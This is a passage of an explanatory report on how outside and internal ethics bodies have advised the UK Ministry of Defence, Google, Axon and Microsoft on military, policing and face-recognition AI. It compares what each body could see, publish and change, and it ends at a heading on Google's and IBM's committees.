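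The panel did not meet again until December. In between, the government published its Strategic Defence Review, which called for much wider military use of AI. Members said in December that the review had missed an opportunity by not recognizing the ministry's part in shaping norms and law for military AI, but this was about six months too late to affect the text. They also asked to meet more often.

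Panel members also gave the Ministry of Defence some advice that suited it well, suggesting that its updated policy consider the ethical risks of not using AI and present ethics as a way to help the military move faster. This is reasonable, since clear limits can give staff the confidence to use a tool, but it gave officials little reason to slow down. The ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future, and its chief scientific adviser filled in.

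The ministry has since replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, from autumn 2026. The ministry's web page still described the panel in the present tense in August 2026. The new group could do the same work, and its terms of reference would show whether its job still includes ethics. The French committee's recent work is harder to follow because it publishes opinions but no running record of its meetings.

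Drone Wars UK also reported that a new British unit, Taskforce RAID, has £100 million to speed up military AI, and that ministers have allowed it to bypass some standard financial and procedural controls. Like the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, the unit is responsible for speeding up projects and has the power to change how they run.

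## Google's ethics councils and its pledge on weapons

Google agreed to set up its first ethics board in 2014 as part of buying the London AI company DeepMind. It later hosted a panel of reviewers for DeepMind's medical software and announced an outside advisory council, which never met. Google's firmest ethical commitment, a 2018 pledge not to build weapons, came from a staff protest.

### The board DeepMind's founders wanted

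DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most kinds of thinking. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million (Fortune, 2019). Google promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a research scientist who resigned over the company's military work. Google also agreed to an ethics board.

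Google has never published a list of the board's members. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 Economist article based mostly on anonymous interviews, reported that all three DeepMind founders sat on it. Its sources said the two companies had signed an agreement before the sale that gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever created it. That would be binding power, which very few ethics boards have had. But the technology did not exist yet, so the board could go for years without a decision to make. The agreement apparently gave it no say over the software DeepMind was already writing.

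Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a Google AI safety council, apparently the same body, that met only once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk was a member. Hassabis, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt also attended. Musk's chief of staff recalled that Musk left thinking the council was worthless. In December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, a rival laboratory, which would have made it awkward for him to oversee DeepMind.

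Google does not seem to have announced the board's end. Hassabis sought a stronger arrangement, in which DeepMind would leave Google's direct control and answer to a semi-independent board, but Turner writes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. Hassabis then decided to rely on personal trust and having a say in decisions. He had asked for such a board twice, but Turner quotes him as doubting that it would "do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

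None of these accounts mentions a project that the board examined, so there is no documented decision to credit it with. The founders had obtained the promise about military use as a separate term of the sale, before the board could meet.

### Reviewers who could publish

DeepMind Health, the division that Suleyman built, left a much better record. Its first product, Streams, was a mobile app that alerted hospital staff to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. In 2016 the company invited nine outsiders to scrutinize its work with Britain's National Health Service. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the panel, which met four times a year, according to the Science Media Centre.

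The reviewers were unusually independent. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, praised the company for giving them full access and their own budget without requiring non-disclosure agreements. They could therefore publish criticism, unlike the outside members of the British defense panel, but their power was still only advisory.

The panel was also created too late to prevent DeepMind's 2015 agreement with the Royal Free hospital trust in London, under which the trust gave the company the records of about 1.6 million patients. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law by sharing them.

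The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) published its first report that same week. The panel had commissioned work on how the company involved patients and the public, and its advice to involve them more was the advice the company most visibly followed. DeepMind Health (2017) published a reply listing the panel's recommendations and the changes it was making in response. The panel reviewed the company's progress a year later.

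It is less clear that the reviewers caused the change. Just before their report came out, DeepMind (2017) admitted that it had not done enough to tell patients about its work or let them question its priorities. It said it had since drawn up an engagement strategy and held a public event in September 2016. The reviewers may have prompted these steps in private, since they had already begun asking questions. But *New Scientist* had exposed the scale of the Royal Free data transfer in spring 2016, which gave DeepMind a strong reason to start talking to patients anyway.

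The second report, in June 2018, covered the company's finances and ownership. The reviewers asked DeepMind Health to explain how it made its money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018). They also worried that it could become a monopoly, as Lovett reported in *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) urged the company to strengthen its separation from Alphabet, Google's parent, so that its commitments would last. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, thanked the reviewers for their "robust challenges" and said the company was still developing its business model.

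Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind did the opposite of what the panel had advised on separation. It announced that the Streams team would move into Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind said the panel had suited a British unit but was unlikely to be the right structure for a global one. This is the best-documented decision in Google's dealings with outside ethics advisers, because the panel had given specific, public advice before the company went against it. The reviewers' budget and freedom to speak did not help them, because the company could dissolve the unit they oversaw.

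### Staff protest and the weapons pledge

While the health reviewers were preparing their second report, Google employees were objecting to the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, because it could help the military choose targets. About 4,000 signed a petition, according to The Next Web, and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, but then decided not to renew the contract.

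In June 2018 Pichai published Google's AI principles. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury ...". It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

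The wording was loose enough that Google could arguably have renewed Maven under its own principles. Software that finds vehicles in drone video does not itself injure anybody, and whether it "directly facilitates" injury depends on how soon a strike follows and who else checks the target. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told MIT Technology Review, in *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, that academics, campaigners and senior technology employees considered the principles flexible enough that Google would not have to make any real sacrifice. He added that Google had not properly defined how it would enforce them.

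Google's AI principles affected at least one large contract. In October 2018 the company dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud computing deal worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked the government certifications for parts of the job, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor.

Reports of the Maven dispute do not mention any ethics board advising Google to leave the program or to write the pledge. DeepMind's board, if it still existed, had no known role. Employees petitioned and resigned before the decision, demanding roughly what Google then did, and it is hard to think of another reason for Google to give up a contract it had been defending. That summer, DeepMind, Hassabis, Legg and Google's Jeff Dean also signed a separate public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

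### Eight advisers and no meetings

Google's next ethics body grew partly out of the Maven protest, as *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) noted. On March 26, 2019, the company announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to consider difficult questions that arose under its AI principles. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples. The council was also likely to discuss whether Google should work on military applications, according to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019).

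Five of the eight members were academics:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy at Carnegie Mellon;
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences;
- De Kai, a language-technology researcher in Hong Kong;
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath;
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford.

The others were William Burns, a former U.S. deputy secretary of state; Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation; and Dyan Gibbens, who ran Trumbull, a drone and automation company with customers in energy and defense.

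The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. Walker wrote that the members would provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work", and gave the council no power to block anything.

Acquisti withdrew within days, writing on Twitter that this was not the right forum for him. On April 1, employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. They cited her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination over sexual orientation and gender identity, and called her anti-trans and anti-immigrant. O'Brien and Lerman report in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that more than 2,400 employees signed.

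Gibbens's membership caused a smaller dispute. She headed a company that sold drone services, and Google had invited her to advise it on military AI, among other things, less than a year after the Maven protest. Piper reported that this reopened the argument among employees over whether Google should do military AI work at all. There is a reasonable case for including someone with her background, because a council that discusses drones should include someone who knows how they operate. That case would have been easier to make if Google had also invited a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, as Britain's Ministry of Defence later did.

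The employees had asked Google to remove one member of the council. Google instead ended the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it. In a note added to the original announcement, the company said that ATEAC "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

### What members and critics said

Bryson, who describes herself as liberal, had defended political diversity on the council and did not think it was for show. She told O'Brien and Lerman that companies such as Google worry about liability, so they have a practical reason to show that they tried to build their products properly. After Google cancelled the council, she hoped the company would find another way to work through hard problems with outsiders. James complained in the Washington Post that Google's employees had been hostile to her when she had wanted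 to help.

Many critics thought the council would have achieved little even with different members. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, told MIT Technology Review that such a group needs the authority to say no to projects. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or products when AI was developing so fast. Patrick Lin, lead author of the Navy's 2008 report on military robots, pointed out that Google had appointed only one philosopher, and compared this to a council on AI law with only one lawyer.

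Raicu's objection is hard to answer, and it also applies to the British panel's quarterly meetings. Gregory's is less decisive, since the health reviewers also lacked a veto and still produced specific, public advice. ATEAC's members might have done the same if Google had given them similar access and let them publish in their own name. Walker promised neither in his announcement, although he encouraged members to share general lessons in their other work.

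Ben Wagner, a researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, told O'Brien and Lerman that ATEAC was an example of ethics washing. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought corporate ethics efforts were on the whole "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", but he thought companies had yet to prove it in practice. ATEAC never gave Google any advice to follow or ignore, so its history can't settle this disagreement.

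Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, concluded that "direct organizing works". Employee protests had ended a Google military contract in 2018 and an advisory council in 2019, while no outside adviser had publicly changed a comparable decision. But the 2019 protest also removed a body that might have discussed military work with Google's leaders during the years they were reconsidering it.

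### Dropping the pledge

On February 4, 2025, Hassabis, by then head of the merged Google DeepMind, co-authored a post announcing new AI principles. They omitted the earlier list of applications that Google would not pursue, including its bans on weapons and surveillance. Google now commits more generally to human oversight and to following international law and human rights. Hassabis has defended the change by arguing that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail.

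Turner reports that Hassabis later told staff that the principles hadn't changed, and that the test was whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner objects that people adopt a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, and that weighing each case as it arises lets them do so. Google's approach does have an advantage, because a broad ban on weapons could also exclude defensive systems that many people would accept, such as missile defense, which Turner himself wanted to allow. But Google could have rewritten the ban to permit such uses instead of deleting the whole list.

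No outside ethics body appears to have had a part in the decision to remove the pledge. The health reviewers and ATEAC had disbanded years earlier, and nothing suggests that DeepMind's original board was still meeting. Google has internal committees for such matters, and they may well have reviewed the change, but the company has not published any advice they gave. Google's leaders made the pledge in 2018 under pressure from employees, and removed it in 2025 under pressure from competitors and a large military market.

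### Military work since 2025

Later in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google and other leading AI companies, according to Reuters. Google's Gemini models became available to staff across the department. But in February 2026 Google left a $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

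On April 27, 2026, Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The military may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The two sides agreed that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google had not obtained even the limited contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI seemed to have.

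Google's spokesperson called the arrangement "a responsible approach to supporting national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Other large suppliers had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk, so Google had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. This time the company went ahead, even though more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to reject classified work.

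Turner, a Google employee, tried to create an ethics body before the company signed the contract. That spring he drafted a 25-page framework with contract terms and a seven-member review body, including two seats for Google's cloud business. The body would have advised on contracts and could have delayed one by at most ten days. If executives overruled it, Google's AI staff would be told in a yearly report. Turner sent the plan to Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy officials. They passed Turner on to staff who expected an answer to take months, and Google signed the contract before anyone gave him an assessment. This is Turner's account, and he allows that there may have been a legitimate complication. Still, Google's leaders had a detailed proposal for ethics review while they were negotiating, and he saw no sign that they used it.

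Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). That suggests some internal check on the April contract, but Google has not disclosed who carried it out or what they advised.

Turner and several colleagues resigned. A Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October, citing contracts with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Dean also left, to start a company with three colleagues (Axios, 2026, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*), but he has not publicly linked his departure to the contract.

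Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned in October, said Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using the company's AI. If he is right, even a new ethics board with binding power over Google could review contracts before the company signed them, but not military uses the company didn't know about.

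## Axon's ethics board and police technology

Axon, an Arizona company, makes Taser stun weapons and is the leading American supplier of police body cameras. From 2018 to 2022 it consulted an outside ethics board about products it was still planning. Like Google's short-lived council, the board could only advise, but it met regularly, studied particular products and published its advice.

### What members saw and could publish

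Axon created its ethics board to advise on new policing technology, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The board then had 11 members, including lawyers, computer scientists and people with police backgrounds. One member, Barry Friedman, was a law professor who directed the Policing Project, a nonprofit center at New York University. Another, Jeremy Gillula, worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, but served in a personal capacity. Axon chose the first members. Existing members suggested later ones, and the board ratified them.

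Axon offered each board member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, or $15,000 in all. Meetings usually lasted two days, so members had far more time than the British defense panel, which had two hours a quarter.

Most of the civil rights advocates Axon invited to join its ethics board declined. In April 2018, EFF and 41 other groups wrote to the board, calling real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical. They also wanted the board to give a central role to people from heavily policed neighborhoods. The board conceded that its membership was not diverse enough, and said it had "at least one member from affected communities".

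Some advocates had also objected to the non-disclosure agreements. Members had to keep products confidential during development but could discuss them freely once Axon made them public. If Axon dropped a product before then, they had to stay silent about it. The board believed its discussions had changed which products Axon developed, but it could not describe any unannounced products that the company had abandoned.

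Axon promised to bring ethically risky products to the board before launching them, and to explain what its algorithms were for and what data it had trained them on. At first the company's presentations left members little time for discussion, and in one case members learned about a product shortly before the meeting to discuss it. Axon then began sending material in advance and scheduling meetings to fit product development. The board reported in 2019 that Axon had never refused it information.

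The Policing Project ran the board's meetings and drafted the board's reports, and Axon contributed $20,000 toward the project's costs. Most claims about the board's influence therefore come from people who had worked hard to give it influence.

### Face recognition on body cameras

In spring 2018 Axon had not built face recognition into its cameras, but its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, said the idea was "under active consideration", according to Government Technology's *If Facial Recognition Comes to Body Cameras How Will Government Respond*. Cameras were getting cheaper, and NPR's *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018) pointed out that the feature could help Axon sell software subscriptions. Axon had not announced a launch date, and by June 2019 it was telling its ethics board that no staff were working on adding face matching, which compares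 a face with a database to identify someone, to a product.

The board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for body cameras, which move and often film in bad light. It argued that a claim of 99 percent accuracy meant little unless the seller described the test conditions. The software also made more mistakes with people of color, women and young people.

The board preferred to talk about false positives, which flag the wrong person, and false negatives, which miss the right one. Reducing one usually increases the other, so the best setting depends on the use. Some false positives might be acceptable in a search for a missing person with dementia, but in a search for a violent suspect, a false positive could lead an officer to expect danger from an innocent person.

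Members tested their reasoning on three uses they expected to be relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten a license, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. Even the first was difficult, because members did not know how often police took drivers to the station just to identify them, and they doubted that asking for consent would protect a driver who felt unable to refuse an officer.

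Axon's ethics board recommended that the company commit not to develop face matching products for body cameras or for Evidence.com, its online storage system for police evidence. On June 27, 2019, Axon CEO Rick Smith agreed that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns" and cited the technical limitations of body cameras, according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). An Axon representative told MIT CSAIL (2019), a computer science laboratory, that the company would not commercialize face matching on its body cameras and that it encouraged other companies to consider doing the same. This commitment was narrower than the recommendation because it covered only the sale of face matching on body cameras and left Axon free to continue its research.

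Poor accuracy might have kept the feature off the market anyway. In August 2018, ten months before the report, Smith said on an earnings call that the technology was not accurate enough for police to act on, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. The board had met once by then and may have influenced him, but his own engineers could have told him the same thing. Battery life was another obstacle, since a camera could not scan faces continuously for a whole shift.

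Axon also faced political pressure. When it made its commitment, California legislators were considering a ban on face recognition in police body cameras, and Massachusetts legislators were considering a halt to government use of the technology, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, has also refrained from using face recognition to identify people with its cameras, and several large technology companies later stopped selling face recognition to police.

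Smith said in an interview at the time that without the board, Axon might have gone ahead before it understood what could go wrong. The most likely effect of the board's advice was to turn Smith's doubts into a public commitment, which was harder to abandon quietly. Axon had no product of this kind about to ship, so the advice probably did not prevent an imminent serious mistake.

### The social media tool

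In 2020 Axon developed a feature for Axon Citizen, its system for collecting evidence from the public, that would have let people capture social media posts and web pages and send them to the police. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos and over-policing, and about whether the feature would protect people who submitted evidence of police misconduct.

In response, Axon disconnected the feature from Axon Citizen, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* says that Axon "discontinued" it. These outcomes differ because a disconnected tool could still exist elsewhere in Axon's software. Either way, the public could no longer use the feature to send posts to the police.

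The case for the board's influence is stronger here than with face recognition. Axon had built the feature, the board raised specific objections, and the company changed course. No comparable public campaign or pending law explains the change. Still, Axon might have found that few police departments wanted the tool, and a minor feature is easy to give up.

### License-plate readers

A license-plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate to text and checks it against a list of vehicles the police are looking for. Many systems also store the time and place of every scan, even if the car isn't on the list. In May or June 2019, Axon told the board that it planned to build readers into its next dashboard camera, according to the *Second Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Early systems had cost nearly $25,000 per car, so most departments had only a few,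 but Axon's version could put a reader in every patrol car.

The board published 15 recommendations on October 23, the day Axon announced its plate reader. It wanted police to limit alerts to serious matters, keep scans for the shortest useful time and record every search of old data. It also wanted Axon never to take a share of fines and to let departments turn off immigration alerts. The board declined to endorse either plate readers in general or Axon's decision to sell them.

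The board also wanted officers to check a plate visually before stopping a car. Axon planned to register a scan only when the software estimated at least a 90 percent chance that it had read every character correctly. If those estimates are well calibrated, about one in ten scans at the threshold will be wrong, and a wrong scan can lead to a dangerous traffic stop.

In 2020, after further meetings, Axon agreed to adopt "nearly all" of the updated recommendations for its Fleet 3 camera, according to the Policing Project. But the company had proposed some of the safeguards itself. It had told the board that it could let departments choose their alerts and that it could track whether scans were concentrated in particular neighborhoods. Departments that did not cooperate with federal immigration enforcement might also have demanded the option to turn off immigration alerts anyway. The board therefore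 more plausibly influenced the product as a whole than any one setting.

Axon kept its plan to sell license plate readers. EFF called the board's report "damning", but the board had expected cheap readers to spread with or without Axon, so it tried to make Axon's less harmful. If the lower price put readers in many more police cars, even a well-designed product could have increased total surveillance. Much also depended on police departments, which could change the default settings.

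### The Taser drone

Smith had described armed drones for schools in a 2019 book, *The End of Killing*. In 2021 Axon brought the board a narrower plan, a drone that would let police fire a Taser remotely when an officer might otherwise use a gun. Members considered the plan for more than a year. Many feared that police would misuse the drone or use force more often, especially in communities that were already overpoliced.

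A few weeks before Axon's public announcement, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The minority could reasonably argue that a Taser fired in place of a gun could save a life. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

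On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places. It planned to install the drones in advance and support them with live-streaming surveillance cameras. Axon's ethics board had never reviewed this use and had warned the company for years against constant real-time surveillance.

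Board members learned of the school plan only that week and pleaded with Smith not to announce it. They then wrote a statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, which carries two Associated Press stories. The statement was unanimous, so even members who had supported the police pilot opposed the announcement. Axon posted the statement on Twitter shortly after announcing the plan.

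Smith said he went public because in six months people would have forgotten the pain of the shooting and focus on what could go wrong. He denied ignoring the board and said the public dispute proved it was "not a whitewash". Friedman replied that there was no reason to rush, because even by its own best estimate Axon would not have a working product for a couple of years. He also said drones could not fly through closed classroom doors, to which Smith suggested they could travel through vents.

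Axon paused the project on Sunday, June 5, and nine ethics board members published their resignations on Monday, according to Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*. The Associated Press dated the pause to Monday and presented it as following the resignations. But in announcing the pause, Smith regretted that some members "have chosen to withdraw", so he apparently knew they were leaving. If Barrett's dates are right, the published resignations did not cause the pause, though the prospect of them may have. Public criticism had also been growing since Thursday, and the record does not show how much it and the board each influenced the decision.

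Sources disagree about whether the board had 12 or 13 members, but at least two-thirds of them left. Those who left wrote that they had accepted having only advisory power and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time the company had broken its promise to consult them. The vote did not prevent the announcement, and it took a public dispute to get Axon to pause the project. Even then, Axon gave up little in the short term. According to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said that the delivery date he had suggested was never a launch schedule.

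### A drone maker and a new council

In January 2023 former board members published the report they had begun before resigning. They wanted accuracy and safety thresholds for any Taser drone, approval by local lawmakers, and a human decision behind every use of force. That April Axon said it still saw a long-term opportunity for robots with "less-lethal" weapons. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, as The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reported. Some Sky-Hero machines could already distract people with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle.

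Police use unarmed drones for many purposes, so the purchase does not prove that Axon had resumed the school project. But Axon told The Markup in September 2023 that Taser drones were still in research and development, and that most of the interest came from public safety agencies. The company had moved back toward the police use that the board had rejected 8 to 4. It had not shipped a Taser drone to any customer, according to its 2022–2023 annual report.

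Axon defended the research with an estimate based on a database of fatal police shootings. It calculated that a better handheld Taser could prevent about 40 percent of these deaths, and that adding drones could raise the total to as much as 72 percent. The estimate would be a strong argument for the drones if it were right, but Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. An estimate from past shootings also can't include new cases in which officers use a Taser drone because it is easy to use.

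In September 2022, Axon announced a successor to the board, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Its members are community leaders, academics and advocates of restorative justice from the United States and Britain. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* calls the council independent and says it reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that Axon's website had no public reports from it. Axon later offered a year-end report for 2023.

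Early access is valuable, and the old board had argued for it. But it also had outside staff and published its advice on named products, so outsiders could see where it disagreed with Axon. By September 2023 its reports were no longer on Axon's website, although the Policing Project still hosts them.

The old board had also urged Axon to make its products easy to audit. In *Axon's generative AI-powered policing tool allegedly designed to evade accountability*, written for EFF, Guariglia and Maass (2025) argue that the company designed Draft One, which uses AI to write police reports, to defy transparency.

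### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On December 2, 2025, Axon and police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* reported that up to 50 officers would take part until the end of the month. The software looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as being dangerous or likely to escape, and another 724 with serious warrants. Officers did not receive alerts during the trial, and staff examined the matches later at the station.

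In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) described this as research rather than a product launch. He argued that the software had become much more accurate, that rules for overseeing it were clearer and that police wanted it. He also cited a survey in which 78 percent of American adults thought face recognition could help find missing people. He wrote that Axon had never stopped its laboratory research and was proceeding with insights from the new council, but he did not say what the council had recommended.

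The old board objected to face recognition on body cameras as the technology stood in 2019, but left open whether it could ever be ethical. So a trial six years later doesn't automatically contradict the board's advice. The table compares the trial with what the board had asked for.

| The board's position in 2019 | The Edmonton trial |
|---|---|
| Much better accuracy in real conditions | Axon said accuracy had improved, and the trial was to test it in the field |
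| Equal performance across groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| An open, democratic decision before adoption | Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement |
| Evidence of benefits before development | Axon and the police hoped to gather some in the trial |
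| Limits on what police can do with the tool | Police chose the watch list; human reviewers checked every match |

The design still followed some of the board's reasoning. Smith wrote that Axon would accept missing more suspects to avoid flagging the wrong person, the balance the board had favored for police enforcement. He also promised that the system would immediately discard faces that did not resemble anyone on the list. But the list was much longer than the "small subset" of wanted people in the board's 2019 example.

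The length of the list matters because the software compares each face with everyone on it. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, an error rate chosen only for illustration. With 7,000 people on the list, and treating the comparisons as independent, the chance that a given passer-by triggers a false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^7,000 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percent. Among 10,000 passers-by who are not on the list, about 70 would trigger one. A list of 70 people would produce fewer than one. Edmonton police said they would limit the matching to investigations and calls, which should reduce the number of faces the cameras scan.

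Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was a great idea in principle but that this one lacked transparency and accountability, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and thought elected legislators should decide whether police could use the technology. Axon would not name the company that supplied the face recognition model. The trial began without the privacy commissioner's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

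The 2019 commitment kept face matching off Axon's body cameras for more than six years. That is a substantial delay, but it began because the software was weak and may have ended because the software improved. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* warned in 2019 that Axon was holding back only "for now". The group objected that even accurate face recognition would turn a tool for watching the police into one for watching the public. Axon had based its commitment largely on accuracy, so it could reconsider once it judged the software good enough, without answering that objection.

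Axon continued to expand in Canada in 2026. It had signed a contract with Toronto in late 2025 without competing bids, and was lobbying the federal government and several provinces about body cameras, according to *U.S.-based companies lobby police departments across Canada about body cameras* (Azizi Kashi, 2026). Police in Charlottetown, Prince Edward Island, asked for money to expand a pilot to 20 cameras. Alberta had required its police to wear body cameras as a transparency measure two years before Edmonton tried using them to search for faces, though buying the cameras does not commit a police force to face recognition.

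## Internal review committees at Google, Microsoft and IBM

Internal review committees at large technology companies can turn a customer away, but their members are employees, and the public usually learns of a decision only if the company talks about it. Axon's outside advisers, by contrast, could publish their disagreements with the company but could not stop a sale. Microsoft set up its committee in 2017, and Google and IBM followed in 2018, according to *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters investigation published by Euronews. Google's internal committees are separate from ATEAC, the outside council it dissolved in 2019.

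### How a case moves through Microsoft

Microsoft has described its procedure in some detail. A review starts when an employee reports a "sensitive use" of AI, which may be a product in development or something a customer has asked for. Employees must report a system if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to health care;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
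- restrict someone's human rights.

Under its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook, Microsoft has teams look for sensitive uses when they assess a new system's impact, and again at least once a year. The company's Office of Responsible AI also defines and updates a list of "restricted uses", according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The procedure depends on staff recognizing a problem and reporting it. In 2020 more than 145,000 employees took a course that covered how to do this, according to Microsoft (2021).

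Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training page, sets out the steps that follow a report:

1. The report goes to a "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who advises colleagues on the company's AI rules.
2. The Champ gathers the facts with the project team and the Office of Responsible AI, and looks for an earlier case that settles the matter.
3. If there is no precedent, or the case needs more expertise, a working group of specialists discusses it.
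4. The working group can pass the case up to Aether, a committee that advises Microsoft's senior leaders on AI.
5. Senior leaders decide new kinds of cases with a high impact.

Microsoft has since reorganized some of this, and a team in the Office of Responsible AI now handles the cases with help from a panel of specialists in fields such as human rights, privacy and security. They work under a council of corporate vice presidents led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the council holds oversight meetings every quarter.

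Reviewers can advise against a project, narrow its scope or set conditions. Microsoft limited which customers could use Custom Neural Voice, software that imitates a particular person's voice. It also defined the acceptable uses and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker was taking part (Microsoft, 2022).

The training page describes how a case moves up the company but does not mention a way to appeal a decision. Escalation may serve that purpose for a project team, which can presumably take its objections to senior leaders. It is less clear how someone outside the company, such as a driver whose face the software will scan, could challenge an approval. An employee who thinks a review was too lenient can use Microsoft's whistleblower process, which the company recently updated to cover concerns about AI.

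Microsoft's training page illustrates the procedure with a law enforcement agency that wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up prison check-in, and identify prisoners as they moved around the building. The working group decided that Microsoft would not support use at traffic stops, because the technology was not mature enough and a wrong match could lead to a wrongful arrest. It allowed a trial version for the prison, on condition that people kept control of the system, staff received training, and the agency came back to Microsoft before using it for anything else.

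It is not entirely clear who ended the plan for traffic stops. According to the training page, Microsoft explained the problems and the customer "decided not to pursue that scenario". In 2021, Microsoft described a similar request from a California police department, which wanted real-time face recognition on body cameras and dashboard cameras, and said it had turned down the deal. Microsoft dated its decision against this use to 2018, a year before Axon's board gave similar advice. The two accounts may describe the same agency, but Microsoft doesn't say so.

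### Google's and IBM's committees

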